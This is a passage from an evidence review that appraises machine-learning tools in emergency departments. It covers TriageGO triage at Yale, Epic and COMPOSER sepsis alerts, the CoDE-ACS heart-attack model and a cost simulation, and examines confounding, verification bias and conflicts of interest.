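| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| High acuity (levels 1 and 2) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Low acuity (levels 4 and 5) | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Critical-care patients rated high-acuity | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Emergency-surgery patients rated high-acuity | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

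Before the tool was introduced, nurses failed to rate 212 of every 1,000 patients who died in hospital or went to intensive care as high-acuity. Afterward, they missed 169, a fifth fewer. They also rated a smaller share of all patients as urgent, so a lower threshold can't explain the improvement. Unless the mix of patients changed, nurses became better at telling who was in danger.

Patients who needed emergency surgery did not benefit. The share of them rated high-acuity fell by two percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and in both periods nurses put about six in ten at level 3 or below. Many of them, such as someone with a broken hip and good pain relief, can safely wait an hour or two, but a boy with testicular torsion can't. The overall percentage doesn't distinguish between these cases.

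The median stay fell by 19 minutes. Adjusting for other differences between the periods reduced this to 15.6 minutes, or 5%.

### The patients now rated low-acuity

If nurses had kept assigning levels in the old proportions, about 21,800 patients would have received level 4 or 5 in the second period. Instead, 32,300 did, so nurses probably rated roughly 10,500 people as less urgent than they would have before. Most of these people would otherwise have been level 3, but the high-acuity group was also about 2,200 smaller than it would have been in the old proportions.

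Fewer than 4% of the low-acuity group needed admission both before and after the tool's introduction, which is the study's main reassurance about these patients. If nurses had moved level 3 patients down at random, the rate should have risen sharply, since level 3 patients are more likely to need admission. The steady rate suggests that the tool mostly identified the right patients to move down.

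Because the low-acuity group grew, a steady admission rate means more admitted patients. At 4%, the maximum number of admitted patients whom nurses first rated low-acuity rises from about 800 to about 1,290. About 75 of the additional 490 would come from the growth in visits, and about 415 from the new way of rating. The admission rate would have had to fall to about 2.5% to keep the maximum at 800.

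An admission from the fast track isn't necessarily harmful. The patient may see someone sooner there than at level 3, although patients whose urgency a tool has underrated usually wait longer. But AHRQ's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department* reports that the acuity level also influences the type of room and whether the patient sees a physician, a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant. A seriously ill patient on the fast track may therefore get a brief assessment from someone who expects a minor problem.

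The 4% includes patients whose dangerous condition was found in that assessment, but not patients who were sent home with one. Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients after the visit, so their figures would not show these misses. If the quicker assessment missed a dangerous condition in one of every 1,000 patients moved down, then over half a year about 10 people would have gone home with one, and the admission rate would be the same.

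*What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), which quotes the study at length, reports that older patients tended to move to higher acuity levels and younger ones to lower levels, and that chest pain became more common in the low-acuity group. This is sensible on average, since a young adult with chest pain is seldom having a heart attack, but it also means that the rare exceptions now start their visit with a low rating.

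The published results don't seem to include the number of diagnostic tests or missed diagnoses. Staff on a fast track may well order fewer tests, which could spare thousands of people a needless blood test or scan, but could also lead to a few serious illnesses being missed. The study doesn't show whether either happened, or whether testing changed at all.

A webinar advertisement from Becker's Hospital Review, *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health* (2025), describes the results less carefully, promising evidence of "safe reclassification of 18.7% of mid-acuity patients". The 18.7% is the relative fall in level 3's share of visits, from 48.8% to 39.7%, not a count of patients who were checked for safety.

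### Winter before, summer after

Seasonal differences may explain part of the improvement at Yale. The three departments introduced TriageGO between 19 May 2021 and 4 April 2023. If those are the starting dates of the first and last departments, the study compared late November to mid-May with mid-May to mid-November at the first, and October to April with April to October at the last. At both, the period without the tool included the whole winter, when respiratory infections fill the wards and patients wait longest for beds.

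Taylor and colleagues adjusted for confounders but acknowledge that seasonal trends could still have affected the results. The study covered only one winter and one summer in each department, and the tool was present only in the summer, so no adjustment can reliably separate the tool's effect from the season's. The staggered start helps only if the middle department switched at a different time of year.

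The distribution of stays also suggests a possible cause outside triage. The cutoff for the shortest quarter of visits fell by 9 minutes, from 182 to 173, while the cutoff for the longest quarter fell by 58 minutes, from 554 to 496. Sending more patients to a fast track should mainly shorten short and medium-length visits. Patients who stay over eight hours are often waiting for a ward bed, and a triage tool doesn't create beds, though a less crowded department might help them a little.

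The time saved for the sickest patients raises the same doubt. *What if AI ran ER triage?* reports that high-acuity patients moved to critical care more than two hours sooner. But only about 4 more in every 100 critical-care patients received a high rating than before, too few to speed up the whole group by two hours. Better availability of intensive care beds seems a more likely explanation.

The tool still almost certainly caused most of the change in acuity levels, because the change is so large and so close to what the designers intended. Season could explain the shorter stays much more easily than the better recognition of critical illness. The 15.6 minutes saved are the least certain of the main results.

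A larger study may come from Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. Dana Sax, who led the studies of triage errors described earlier, is developing a similar tool there for 21 emergency departments. If the departments start using it at different times, her team could compare those with and without the tool in the same month. AHRQ's undated description of the project lists the planned measures as the timeliness of care for critically ill patients, the identification of patients suitable for a fast track, and length of stay. Like the measures at Yale, these don't include missed diagnoses or tests.

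### Nurses who agreed with the tool

Taylor and colleagues also grouped the nurses by how often they accepted the tool's recommendations. Nurses who mostly agreed generally did better than the tool would have done alone, while those who often disagreed did worse than the tool on every measure. A manager could easily conclude that nurses should agree with the tool more often.

The pattern would appear even if nurses never saw the tool's recommendations. Suppose the tool chooses correctly between high and lower acuity for 80 of every 100 patients. An experienced nurse is right for 90 and a new nurse for 60, and their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. The experienced nurse will agree with the tool on 74 patients (72 whom both get right and 2 whom both get wrong), and the new nurse will agree with it on 56 (48 right and 8 wrong). The experienced nurse therefore agrees with the tool more often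 than the new nurse does, and is also more accurate than the tool, while the new nurse is less accurate than it.

Taylor and colleagues also note that the high-agreement nurses may simply have had better clinical judgement and known when to accept the advice. A nurse who accepted every recommendation would do exactly as well as the tool, so the high-agreement nurses must have gained their advantage from the patients for whom they overruled it. Pressing nurses to agree would therefore reduce that advantage and encourage automation bias.

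A better test would compare each nurse's accuracy before and after the tool arrived, or hide the recommendation on randomly chosen shifts. The overall rise from 78.8% to 83.1% is some evidence that the tool helped the average nurse, since it doesn't depend on which nurses chose to agree with the tool.

### What the tool is worth to a hospital

Levin and colleagues (2026) used the same rollout to estimate how much a hospital could afford to pay for such a tool. They counted 9.6% more visits in the second period, excluding patients who left before staff had decided what to do with them. Revenue rose from $138.3 million to $153.7 million. How much the hospitals gained depends on what an extra visit costs, and the team calculated this in two ways.

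The average visit brought in $1,698 and cost an estimated $1,600. In the hospital's accounts, about 70% of that cost is fixed, because the building and most of the staff are there whether or not the patient comes. Another 20% is for supplies and drugs, and 10% is for overtime and temporary staff. If a department can fit in one more patient without more staff time, the visit adds about $320 in costs and leaves a surplus of almost $1,400. Public agencies usually assume that every visit costs the average amount, which would make the surplus $98.

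If visits become 5% shorter and a crowded department uses the time to see 105 patients instead of 100, the five extra patients are worth about $6,900 by the hospital's method and $490 by the public one. That is roughly $66 or $5 for each of the 105 visits. Levin and colleagues' exact break-even prices are $66.02 and $4.69.

Across all the Yale departments, the estimated increase in operating margin is $12.6 million by one method and $0.9 million by the other. The hospital's method is more realistic over six months, when rotas and buildings are largely fixed. It becomes less realistic over several years, because a department that stays 10% busier will eventually hire more staff.

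Both totals credit the tool with all of the extra visits, which is more than the evidence supports. By the model's logic, a 5% shorter stay makes room for about 5% more patients, but visits rose by almost twice that. A shorter stay also doesn't bring more people to the department. It can lead some patients to stay who would otherwise have left, but only about 1,940 left early in the first period, equal to a quarter of the 7,795 extra visits, and the share who left early barely fell, from 2.3% of visits to 2.2%. Part of the growth probably reflects the end of the pandemic, since many Americans were still avoiding hospitals in the winter before the first department's switch.

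In a department with no unmet demand, the tool would be worth up to $8.00 a visit by the hospital's method, but only if managers cut overtime and temporary staff to match. It would lose money at any price by the public method. Patients and insurers paid the extra $15.4 million in revenue. The model does not count missed diagnoses or unnecessary tests, so a hospital could find the tool profitable even if it did nothing for patients.

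The people who made these estimates also stand to gain from them. Levin and Eric Hamrock, a hospital administrator, founded Stocastic in 2017 to develop TriageGO. Jeremiah Hinson, an emergency physician, became its chief medical officer, and Beckman Coulter, a subsidiary of the Danaher Corporation, bought the company in 2022. Danaher funded the economic study and employs Levin and Hinson. They and Johns Hopkins University receive royalties on the technology. Andrew Taylor, who led the Yale study, and his colleague Rohit Sangal report research funding from Beckman Coulter.

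The company was also involved in the analysis. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the rollout made triage fairer, and Levin and Ben Steinhart led the data analysis while affiliated with Beckman Coulter. Becker's advertisement cites this research to support the claim that the tool detects severe illness more accurately, especially in marginalised groups. People with a stake in the product took part in all three studies of the Yale rollout, so an independent evaluation would be more useful than another from the same group. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and the team has published its economic model so that other hospitals can enter their own figures.

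### Infermedica in Istanbul

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a much larger benefit at a very busy state hospital in Istanbul, Turkey. Between 10 October and 1 November 2024, nurses triaged 6,000 adults with the Emergency Severity Index, 6,000 with the Manchester system and 6,000 with Infermedica. Infermedica is a commercial tool that recommends an urgency category from the patient's age, sex and one to three symptoms, plus medical history and vital signs where available.

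| | Infermedica | Emergency Severity Index | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a doctor | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Complications | 4.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Patients in good condition | 59.3% | 49.5% | 40.6% |
| Patients in poor condition | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |

The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47). A triage tool that could prevent more than half of deaths would justify immediate adoption in every hospital.

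There may be a different explanation, because the last two rows of the table show twice as many patients in poor condition in the Manchester group as in the Infermedica group. Boğa suggests that this gap could come from differences in triage accuracy or an imbalance left over from the allocation. But staff classified patients' condition by vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses, which should not depend on the triage system, and chance can't produce so large a gap between randomly assigned groups of 6,000. Either the Manchester patients were sicker from the start or staff classified them differently.

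Boğa adjusted the odds ratio for vital signs and existing illnesses, which should remove some of this bias, but also for triage category, which is the output of the systems being compared. If one system puts heart attack patients in its second category and another puts them in its third, the same category contains different kinds of patients under each system.

Sicker patients can't fully explain the results, because the Infermedica and Emergency Severity Index groups had almost the same share of patients in poor condition, and the odds ratio between them was still 0.61. The implied number of deaths is a bigger problem. An interval as narrow as 0.32 to 0.47 would require roughly 150 deaths in the Infermedica group and 375 in the Manchester group. About 2.5% and 6% of patients would then have died before leaving the department, even though the study excluded anyone with unstable vital signs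 or in need of immediate life-saving treatment. In the PRESC1SE-MI trial, only about 1.2% of patients with suspected heart attacks died or had a new heart attack within a month.

Even if the deaths are real, a 20-minute difference in waiting is unlikely to have caused them in patients who arrived in a stable condition. The waiting times may also be weak evidence about the tool, because all three groups were queuing for the same doctors. The three averages have a mean of 25 minutes, as would be expected if Infermedica patients had simply moved ahead of Manchester patients.

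Other details don't fit together either:

- Boğa describes the patients as randomised but repeatedly calls the study observational. He excluded people who visited more than once during the three weeks, which nobody could have known at their first visit. This also removes patients who came back because of a missed diagnosis.
- Two doctors looked for triage errors in 300 charts per group, but the results list 57, 130 and 162 errors out of 6,000. The percentages would correspond to about 3, 7 and 8 errors in the charts they read, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper gives P < 0.001.
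- Satisfaction scores ran only from 8 to 10 with Infermedica, 7 to 9 with the index and 6 to 8 with the Manchester system. Real surveys of thousands of people nearly always include some very unhappy ones.
- The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after the last patient's visit, on the basis that it involved no intervention beyond standard care. The hospital's standard triage uses three colours and is none of the three systems in the study.

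Boğa reports no funding or ties to the companies, and warns that the study can't firmly establish cause and effect. That warning is right but too weak. The odds ratio of 0.39 shouldn't count as evidence that Infermedica saves lives until someone publishes the underlying data or repeats the study with a clear record of who was assigned to which group.

### An admission predictor in Leiden

The Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands tried a tool that estimates each emergency patient's chance of admission so that staff can plan for beds. It does not order tests or recommend an acuity level, and if it fails to predict an admission, the only effect is that the ward gets less warning. *From prediction to practice* (Raven, de Hond and colleagues, 2026) examines the tool's first four months of use in a department with about 23,000 visits a year.

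Doctors and nurses helped design the display in focus groups, and 22 people advised on training. The predictions appeared shortly after a patient arrived and updated every five minutes. Clinicians preferred not to have more rules, so the display showed a probability for each patient without recommending what to do.

Of the 25 staff who answered a survey after four months, about half said they rarely used the tool and 17% said they never did. Those who did use it mostly wanted to know how many patients would need beds, and which ones. These percentages are rough because so few staff replied, and those who didn't use the tool may have been less likely to answer.

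The predictions remained accurate and well calibrated. One obstacle was that staff had to open the display separately from the patient's record at the start of each shift. A more basic obstacle was that a high probability of admission didn't lead to any set action, such as reserving a provisional bed. Nurses could see that a patient would probably need a bed but had no authority to admit, while doctors tended to wait for test results or a specialist's agreement before acting. The wards were often full in any case.

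With experience, fewer staff thought a live display could support their daily work, and perceived usefulness seemed to fall more among nurses than doctors. Staff also worried less that AI would replace them.

Over the same period, the share of patients in Leiden who stayed more than four hours rose from 19.8% to 26.1%. Raven and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the tool, because hardly any staff used it and the mix of patients had changed. After adjustment, they found no significant link between the tool and length of stay. The change in Leiden indicates how far length of stay can drift in a few months when most staff ignore the tool, which matters when interpreting the 6% fall in Yale's median stay after TriageGO was introduced.

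## Observational studies of screening for sepsis and heart attack

TriageGO assesses every patient, whatever their condition, while other models look for a single dangerous condition, such as sepsis or a heart attack. Missing either can be fatal, and a false alarm can lead to blood tests, antibiotics or an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. Most of the evidence on these models comes from accuracy studies and before-and-after comparisons.

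### How a sepsis alert works

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. No single test can confirm it or rule it out, so doctors consider symptoms, examination findings and test results together. A fever, a fast pulse and confusion can be signs of sepsis, but also of influenza or alcohol withdrawal.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model used in two emergency departments in San Diego. Every hour, a neural network uses the patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, existing illnesses and medicines to estimate the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. If the data look unlike anything in its training records, perhaps because of a typing error, the model returns "indeterminate" instead of a score. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues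 (2021) added this step to reduce false alarms, as they describe in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*.

When the risk passes a threshold, an alert and the main reasons for it appear the next time a nurse opens the patient's chart. The nurse can answer that they suspect no infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately.

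The doctor then decides what to do. In its international guidelines, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) advises taking blood cultures, ideally before the first antibiotic, and measuring lactate. For a blood culture, a laboratory incubates a blood sample to see whether bacteria grow. Lactate builds up when tissues get too little oxygen. If sepsis is probable or the patient is in shock, doctors should ideally start antibiotics within an hour. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they can investigate for up to three hours first. If infection is unlikely, they should withhold antibiotics and keep monitoring the patient. The campaign rates the evidence for all these time limits as very uncertain.

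A sepsis alert affects the patients it misses in much the same way as an early-order tool does. The harm of a false alarm depends on how far staff act on it before they notice the mistake. A second look by a nurse does little harm, but a blood culture can do more. According to *Predictors and Clinical Impact of Positive Blood Cultures in Emergency Department Patients* (2026), only 5% to 15% of cultures taken from emergency patients with suspected infection grow anything. Many of the positive ones are contaminated samples, which can lead to needless antibiotics and longer stays. Under the threshold formula, a hospital should ask for a nurse's check at a fairly low risk of sepsis and give antibiotics only at a higher one.

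### Epic's sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals have used a sepsis model from Epic, which makes their electronic records software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The AUROC was 0.63, not far above guessing. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

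About 12% of the alerts were right, but this overstates their usefulness because doctors had already recognised most of those patients. Only 183 of the patients the model identified had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would have had to respond to alerts for about 38 patients to help one.

Epic had reported much better results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes part of the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise.

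Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 emergency and inpatient visits at four American health systems. With the threshold set to find 60% of sepsis cases, the new version's PPV was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. This means the new version gave about three to seven false alarms for each correct alert, instead of six to thirteen.

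The score that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different number of alerts. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless the patient's blood count is back. Wong and colleagues excluded the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases that began before a reliable score was available. In Michigan, which had the highest share of these cases, counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. Many of these misses would do little harm, because the study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, which suggests that staff had recognised the illness early.

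That definition also causes verification bias. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated doesn't count as a case, so the reported sensitivity is probably too high.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version in a silent trial at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. Their results are closer to what an emergency department would see, because 68% of the 198,494 visits were by emergency patients who went home. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model found 82.4% of sepsis cases, typically 3.4 hours before onset, and 11.4% of the visits it flagged were sepsis cases. It would have flagged about 42,000 visits in five and a half months, or 28 a day at each hospital.

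| Model and setting | Sensitivity | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, Michigan | 33% | 12% | 0.63 |
| Epic version 2, four health systems | 60% | 13–26% | 0.82–0.92 |
| Epic version 2, Mass General Brigham | 82% | 11% | 0.89 |
| COMPOSER, earlier tests | 80% | 20% | 0.94–0.95 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the studies used different thresholds and definitions of sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, 2.9% of visits involved sepsis under the definition used in most research, and 1.2% did under the one American regulators use to judge hospitals. Under the regulators' definition, the model's PPV was only 6.8%, although its AUROC rose to 0.94.

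The Mass General Brigham results include a breakdown by triage level of 4,669 sepsis patients, 38% of whom nurses had rated level 3 or 4. Some of these patients probably became septic only later, but others may have waited longer than was safe. An alert would be most useful for patients at these levels, but it would also raise many false alarms, since only 1.5% of all level 3 and 4 patients had sepsis.

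Results counted per patient can understate how many alerts staff see. Epic's model recalculates the score every 15 minutes, so one wrongly flagged patient can set off a series of alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found a PPV of 14.5% when counting each hospital stay once, but about 4% when counting every prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours, which reduces the interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

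### Deaths after COMPOSER's introduction

COMPOSER's alerts went live in San Diego in December 2022. Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before that date with 1,152 in the 145 days after it. In the second period, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model of earlier trends, which accounted for season, age, severity of illness and Covid infections, predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alerts. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) would mean 22 fewer deaths in five months.

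More than half of that difference is a rise in mortality that the statistical model predicted but that did not happen. Mortality was 10.3% in the earlier period and fell by only 0.8 percentage points, or about nine deaths. Sepsis deaths tend to increase in winter, but the earlier data covered one full winter and part of another, both during the pandemic.

The alerts also seem too few to have saved 22 people. Nurses received about 235 a month, or 1,120 over the study. In earlier work, 20.1% of the model's flags were right. At that rate, about 225 alerts would have been for patients with sepsis. About 26 of those patients would have been expected to die, so the alerts would have had to prevent 22 of those 26 deaths. The live alerts may have been more accurate, or may have picked out sicker patients. The team also suggests that the project made staff more aware of sepsis in general. Nurses had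 training sessions and frequent feedback, which could have helped patients who never triggered an alert.

The death rate could have fallen without any lives being saved, because of how sepsis was defined. Patients counted as septic only if staff took a blood culture and gave them at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. If alerts led staff to do this for people who would have recovered anyway, counting those people would have lowered the death rate. The number of septic patients rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day. If all the extra patients had been certain to survive, adding them would have lowered the death rate from 10.3% to 9.3%. But the rise could also be seasonal, and patients in the two periods had similar severity scores, so the extra patients probably explain only part of the fall.

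Treatment improved modestly. The share of patients who received all the recommended care was 53.4%, compared with an expected 48.4%, and the share who received antibiotics on time was 84.6%, compared with 82.8%. Patients received antibiotics much sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor than when nurses suspected no infection. This difference is weak evidence of the alert's effect, because nurses would have called a doctor for the patients who looked most ill. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

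The study of COMPOSER is encouraging but doesn't establish that the system cut deaths by 17%, the relative reduction its developers report. They acknowledge that they had no comparison hospital over the same months.

Randomised evidence that sepsis alerts speed up treatment is somewhat firmer. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, summarises two trials. One tested Epic's score combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist in 598 patients with sepsis at an American emergency department. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and the median number of days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks rose from 22.5 to 24.1. In the other trial, at a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients treated within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, though the median time fell by only four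 minutes. The American result suggests that even a mediocre model can help if someone is responsible for acting on it.

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim and colleagues, 2024) pooled 22 studies and found 22% lower mortality with electronic alerts (risk ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.92). Any of those studies that compared death rates among diagnosed patients before and after an alert could have the same dilution problem as the San Diego study.

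### Unneeded cultures and antibiotics

COMPOSER's developers did not study patients who turned out not to have sepsis. If only a fifth of the alerts were right, about 190 patients a month had a false alarm, and the results don't show how many of them had unnecessary cultures or antibiotics. Such gaps are common in emergency care, where *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of 11 studies measured any effect on treatment or patients. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, argues that hospitals should judge alerts partly by whether overtreatment gets worse.

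*Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many blood cultures accompany false alarms. Of 659 children with an alert at admission, 80.3% had a blood culture but staff managed only 8.2% as having sepsis, or about ten cultures for each child managed that way. The alert may not have caused those cultures, since doctors often take one from a feverish child anyway. Only 19.7% of the children had a lactate test, so staff don't seem to have followed the full sepsis routine automatically.

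Antibiotic use barely changed in an American programme that combined routine screening with IntelliSep, a blood test for sepsis risk. *Impact of a Sepsis Quality Improvement Initiative on Clinical and Operational Outcomes* (2025) reports that 59.3% of the emergency patients studied received antibiotics before the programme and 59.6% after it began. Nearly everyone in the highest risk band received them, but so did 40% to 50% of those in the lowest. Evidently, a low-risk result did not always reassure doctors enough to withhold antibiotics.

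Software can also discourage testing. During a shortage of culture bottles, an American hospital network trained its staff and added a prompt to the electronic record to limit blood cultures. *Efficacy of a Multicenter Hospital Network's Approach to Enacting Blood Culture Stewardship* (2025) found that the number of patients cultured fell by 34% over 90 days. The death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis went from 6.8% to 5.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the earlier cultures were probably unnecessary, but the death rate is weak evidence that limiting them was safe, because it would exclude any patients whose sepsis went undiagnosed for lack of a culture.

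Antibiotics given as a precaution are often broader than the patient needs. *Trends in Empiric Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic Use for Suspected Community-Onset Sepsis* (2024) covers 6.3 million adults admitted to 241 American hospitals. Among patients who received broad-spectrum drugs for suspected sepsis, laboratories found resistant bacteria in only 9.5%. An alert that leads doctors to give the first dose sooner leaves them less time to find out whether a narrower drug, or none, would be enough.

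### Heart attacks on the ECG

When a clot completely blocks one of the heart's arteries, doctors need to reopen it as fast as possible, usually by passing a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart (catheterisation). They usually call the catheter team when the ECG shows a raised ST segment (the part of the trace just after each main spike) in two or more neighbouring leads.

This rule misses some blocked arteries and flags some patients who have none. A blocked artery at the back of the heart can lower the ST segment in the front leads instead of raising it, so the patient may wait hours for blood tests while heart muscle dies. Inflammation around the heart, thickened heart muscle and a harmless variant common in young men can all raise the segment when no artery is blocked, and these patients may have an emergency procedure they don't need.

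Models such as Queen of Hearts, part of the PMcardio software, use the whole ECG tracing to look for signs of a blocked artery. Tests of these models on stored ECGs are prone to verification bias, because only immediate catheterisation shows clearly whether the artery was blocked on arrival. In patients who were not sent straight to catheterisation, a blocked artery may have reopened before doctors examined it, or they may never have examined it.

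### CoDE-ACS

Patients without the classic ECG pattern usually have a troponin test. Standard pathways compare the result with fixed cut-offs, although troponin also tends to be higher in older people and those with kidney disease. CoDE-ACS, a machine-learning tool developed from Scottish trial data, combines the exact troponin level with age, sex, the time since symptoms began, kidney function, heart rate, blood pressure, ECG findings and a few other details. It gives the probability of a heart attack as a score from 0 to 100.

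A score below 3 puts the patient in the low-probability group, and a score of 61 or more in the high-probability group. Patients with scores in between have a second troponin test, which staff can do at any convenient time because the model accounts for the time between tests.

In 2023 the developers published results for 10,286 patients in seven earlier studies, of whom 13% had a heart attack. After a single blood test:

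| | CoDE-ACS | Fixed troponin cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability | 61% of patients | 27% of patients |
| Heart attacks in the low group | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| High probability | 10% of patients | 16% of patients |
| Heart attacks in the high group | 75.5% | 63.6% |

The low-probability group under CoDE-ACS is more than twice as large as the one under the fixed cut-off, though the two look equally safe. It would contain about 25 heart attacks, compared with 8 under the fixed cut-off. The published sensitivities, 97.9% for CoDE-ACS and 98.3% for the fixed cut-off, imply 27 and 22, so the figures for the fixed cut-off are inconsistent. By the first count, CoDE-ACS would spare about 3,450 more patients a second test and miss 17 more heart attacks, or about one for every 200 additional patients spared. That risk is acceptable to doctors who tolerate 1% but not to those who want 0.1%.

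The overall sensitivity is also high partly because most heart attack patients had a raised troponin on arrival, and nobody would have sent them home. Only 267 of the 1,299 heart attacks were in patients whose first result was normal. If all the misses were in this group, which seems likely, the model missed about one in ten of the hard-to-spot cases.

Lowering the cut-off from 3 to 2 would shrink the low-probability group from 61% to 50% of patients and raise sensitivity to 98.8%. About 100 more people would need a second blood test for each additional heart attack found. A second blood test does little harm, so the lower cut-off looks better for deciding who can skip it, at least where staff and beds aren't short.

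CoDE-ACS may shorten visits more than the earlier second test in PRESC1SE-MI did, because it would let many people skip the second test, as in the Scottish and Australian trials. But its results come from stored data, so unlike those from the RAPIDx AI trial, they can't show how doctors would respond to its scores. A doctor worried about a patient with a score of 2 may still order a second test.

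A newer American model performed similarly on a broader outcome. In *Multisite derivation of a machine learning algorithm using high sensitivity troponin*, Swedien, Miller and colleagues (2026) used records of 91,278 visits to 20 hospitals. The model rated 53.2% of patients as low-risk, and 0.65% of those had a major cardiac event within 30 days. The team included Levin and Hinson from TriageGO, whose employer also owns the maker of the troponin test that the model uses.

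### A simulation of fewer cardiac tests

After doctors rule out a heart attack, many American patients stay for a stress test or a scan of the coronary arteries to check for narrowing that could cause problems later. In *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cost Savings from Emergency Department Chest Pain Patient Evaluation*, Baugh, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimated that if every US emergency department used a tool called Cardio Explorer to decide who needs these tests, it would save $675 million a year, with 688,000 fewer cardiac tests and 537,000 fewer short hospital stays.

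The team ran a Monte Carlo simulation, and no emergency patients took part. The simulation repeated a calculation 1,000 times, each time drawing uncertain inputs at random from a plausible range. The spread of the results reflects the uncertainty in those inputs, but not the chance that the basic assumptions are wrong.

The most important assumption is how many patients the tool would move into a low-risk group. In an American study of the usual scoring system, 38.4% of patients were low-risk. In European studies of Cardio Explorer, 67.7% were. The share who were not low-risk would therefore fall from 61.6% to 32.3%, and the team assumed that testing would fall in proportion:

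18.5% × 32.3 / 61.6 = 9.7%,

where 18.5% is the share of chest pain patients who currently have further cardiac tests within a week. With 8.35 million visits a year and doctors following the advice 95% of the time, that gives about 700,000 fewer tests, close to the published figure.

Each of these inputs is open to doubt. The European patients were outpatients whose doctors had referred them for heart tests, not people arriving at an emergency department. The 18.5% comes from 2011 insurance claims, and better troponin tests have since reduced cardiac testing in the hospitals that adopted them, so there may be fewer tests left to avoid. If doctors followed the advice 80% of the time, the saving would fall to $439 million. The team also assumed that in 90% of cases the cardiac test was the only thing keeping the patient in hospital. At 70%, the saving would be $271 million.

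The main estimate assumes the software costs $50 per patient, and the saving disappears at about $160. The tool also needs blood tests that chest pain patients don't usually have, such as uric acid and cholesterol. About 7 million people a year would have these extra tests to avoid 688,000 cardiac tests, or roughly ten people for each cardiac test avoided. Although the tool would replace some testing as well as remove some, this may be a good exchange because a blood test is far less trouble than a night in hospital.

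The simulation assigns no cost to missed disease. In the European data, about 4.2% of patients whom the tool rated as low-risk had a seriously narrowed coronary artery. If the same were true of the Americans who skipped a test, about 29,000 people a year would go home with undetected disease. Many would suffer little harm, because doctors often treat stable narrowing with drugs and follow-up appointments, but some would have a heart attack that a test might have prevented. Baugh and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which any rule-out tool carries, and call for studies that follow patients for 30 days.

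The researchers also estimate that less radiation would prevent 490 cancers and 250 cancer deaths a year, but warn that these figures are extrapolated from much higher doses and may be too high. Exploris Health, which makes Cardio Explorer, paid for the study, and several of the researchers have financial ties to the company, though they report that it had no part in the design or analysis. A trial in American emergency departments could measure what the study assumed about reclassified patients and count the heart attacks among people who skipped the test.

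## Randomised trials in emergency departments

Few randomised trials have tested machine learning in emergency care. The largest, RAPIDx AI, tested software that helps doctors interpret a raised troponin. MARS-ED showed doctors a patient's predicted risk of death, and a Swedish trial tested a tool to help ambulance dispatchers choose between waiting patients. No published trial appears to have randomised patients to a tool like Toronto's, which orders tests at triage.

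### Sorting the causes of a raised troponin

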